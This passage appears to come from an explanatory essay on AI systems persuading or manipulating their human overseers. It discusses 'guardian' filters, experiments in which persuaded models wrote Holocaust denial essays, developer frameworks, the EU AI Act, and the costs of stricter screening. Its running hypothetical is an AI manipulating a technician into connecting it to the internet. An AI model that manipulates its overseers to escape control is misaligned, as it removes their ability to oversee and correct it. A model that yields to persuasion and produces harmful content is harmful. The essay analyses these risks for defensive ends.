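A weak guardian might therefore hold out if its developers had trained it well for a narrow job. In the main experiment, targets wrote a Holocaust denial essay in one of 90 conversations, although some of the persuaders had refused to ask for it. This suggests that a guardian with a firm rule, such as never approving a network connection, would be safer than one that weighs the arguments each time. It would probably also be safer if the persuader couldn't argue with it. Targets wrote an essay in reply to the first message in 6% of conversations, and by the third message they had done so in 26%.

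The experiment doesn't show that the models came to believe anything, and some attached a disclaimer to what they wrote. Writing an essay on request is also a different task from spotting manipulation. Weaker AI judges have also had mixed results in debates. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% when it was given both sides. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance.

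A guardian can also make its user careless. Suppose the technician would give in to 5% of manipulative messages without help. She then gets a guardian that stops 60% of them, but she trusts whatever it lets through and gives in to 15% of the remaining 40%. She now gives in to 6% of all the manipulative messages, slightly more than before.

### What developers and the law do

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out when a model needs stronger safeguards. The 2023 version tracked persuasion as a dangerous capability, and its highest level described content that could get almost anyone to act against their natural interests. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework. The revised version tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions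 of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

Persuasion fits those criteria poorly, since most of its harm builds up slowly and is hard to measure. But OpenAI's alternatives deal mainly with customers who misuse a model. They are less suited to an AI that persuades its own overseers, where one bad decision might be impossible to undo.

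Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Its threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, likely causing severe harm. This is the right risk to measure, but it is hard to test because researchers can't ethically try to manipulate people into decisions that would seriously harm them.

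The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025. The ban covers subliminal techniques and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones if they seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a choice they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. It applies whether changing people's behavior was the aim or only the effect. A separate provision covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

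Ordinary persuasion remains legal, as it should, but a long series of helpful answers followed by a misleading one would be hard to classify. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. OpenAI signed the code, so it has committed to assessing this risk in Europe even though its own framework no longer tracks it.

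These rules work by changing what developers build and sell. A fine would not deter an AI pursuing its own goal, so the law would protect the technician from such an AI only if it made the developer find the problem first.

### What stricter screening costs

Any filter that stops manipulative messages will also stop some honest ones. Suppose one message in 1,000 is manipulative and would succeed, and a filter blocks 90% of those along with 20% of honest messages. For every 1,000 messages, it prevents 0.9 manipulations and loses about 200 honest messages. The filter is worthwhile only if one manipulation does more than 222 times as much harm as losing one honest message. That could easily be true of requests to connect a dangerous AI to the internet, but is very unlikely for advice about a spreadsheet.

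Warnings may have the same drawback. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether their warnings also weakened accurate and useful arguments. If they did so to the same degree, a chatbot that would have lowered someone's belief in a conspiracy theory by 12 points would lower it by only about six. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a study in which faulty monitoring tools steered people away from accurate information.

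A group's voting rule also affects how many good requests it rejects. Suppose three people each wrongly reject 10% of good requests, independently of one another. If all three must agree, they block 27% of good requests, but if a majority is enough, they block less than 3%. It therefore makes sense to require everyone's agreement for an act that nobody can reverse, and a majority vote for most others.

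Sometimes an organisation can avoid the trade-off by making it less dangerous to believe the AI. The technician's employer could give her a thermometer that the AI can't alter, an engineer to call at night, and a backup cooling system that she can start without connecting anything to the network. She could then act on a warning at once, and if it turned out to be false, the company would waste a little electricity.
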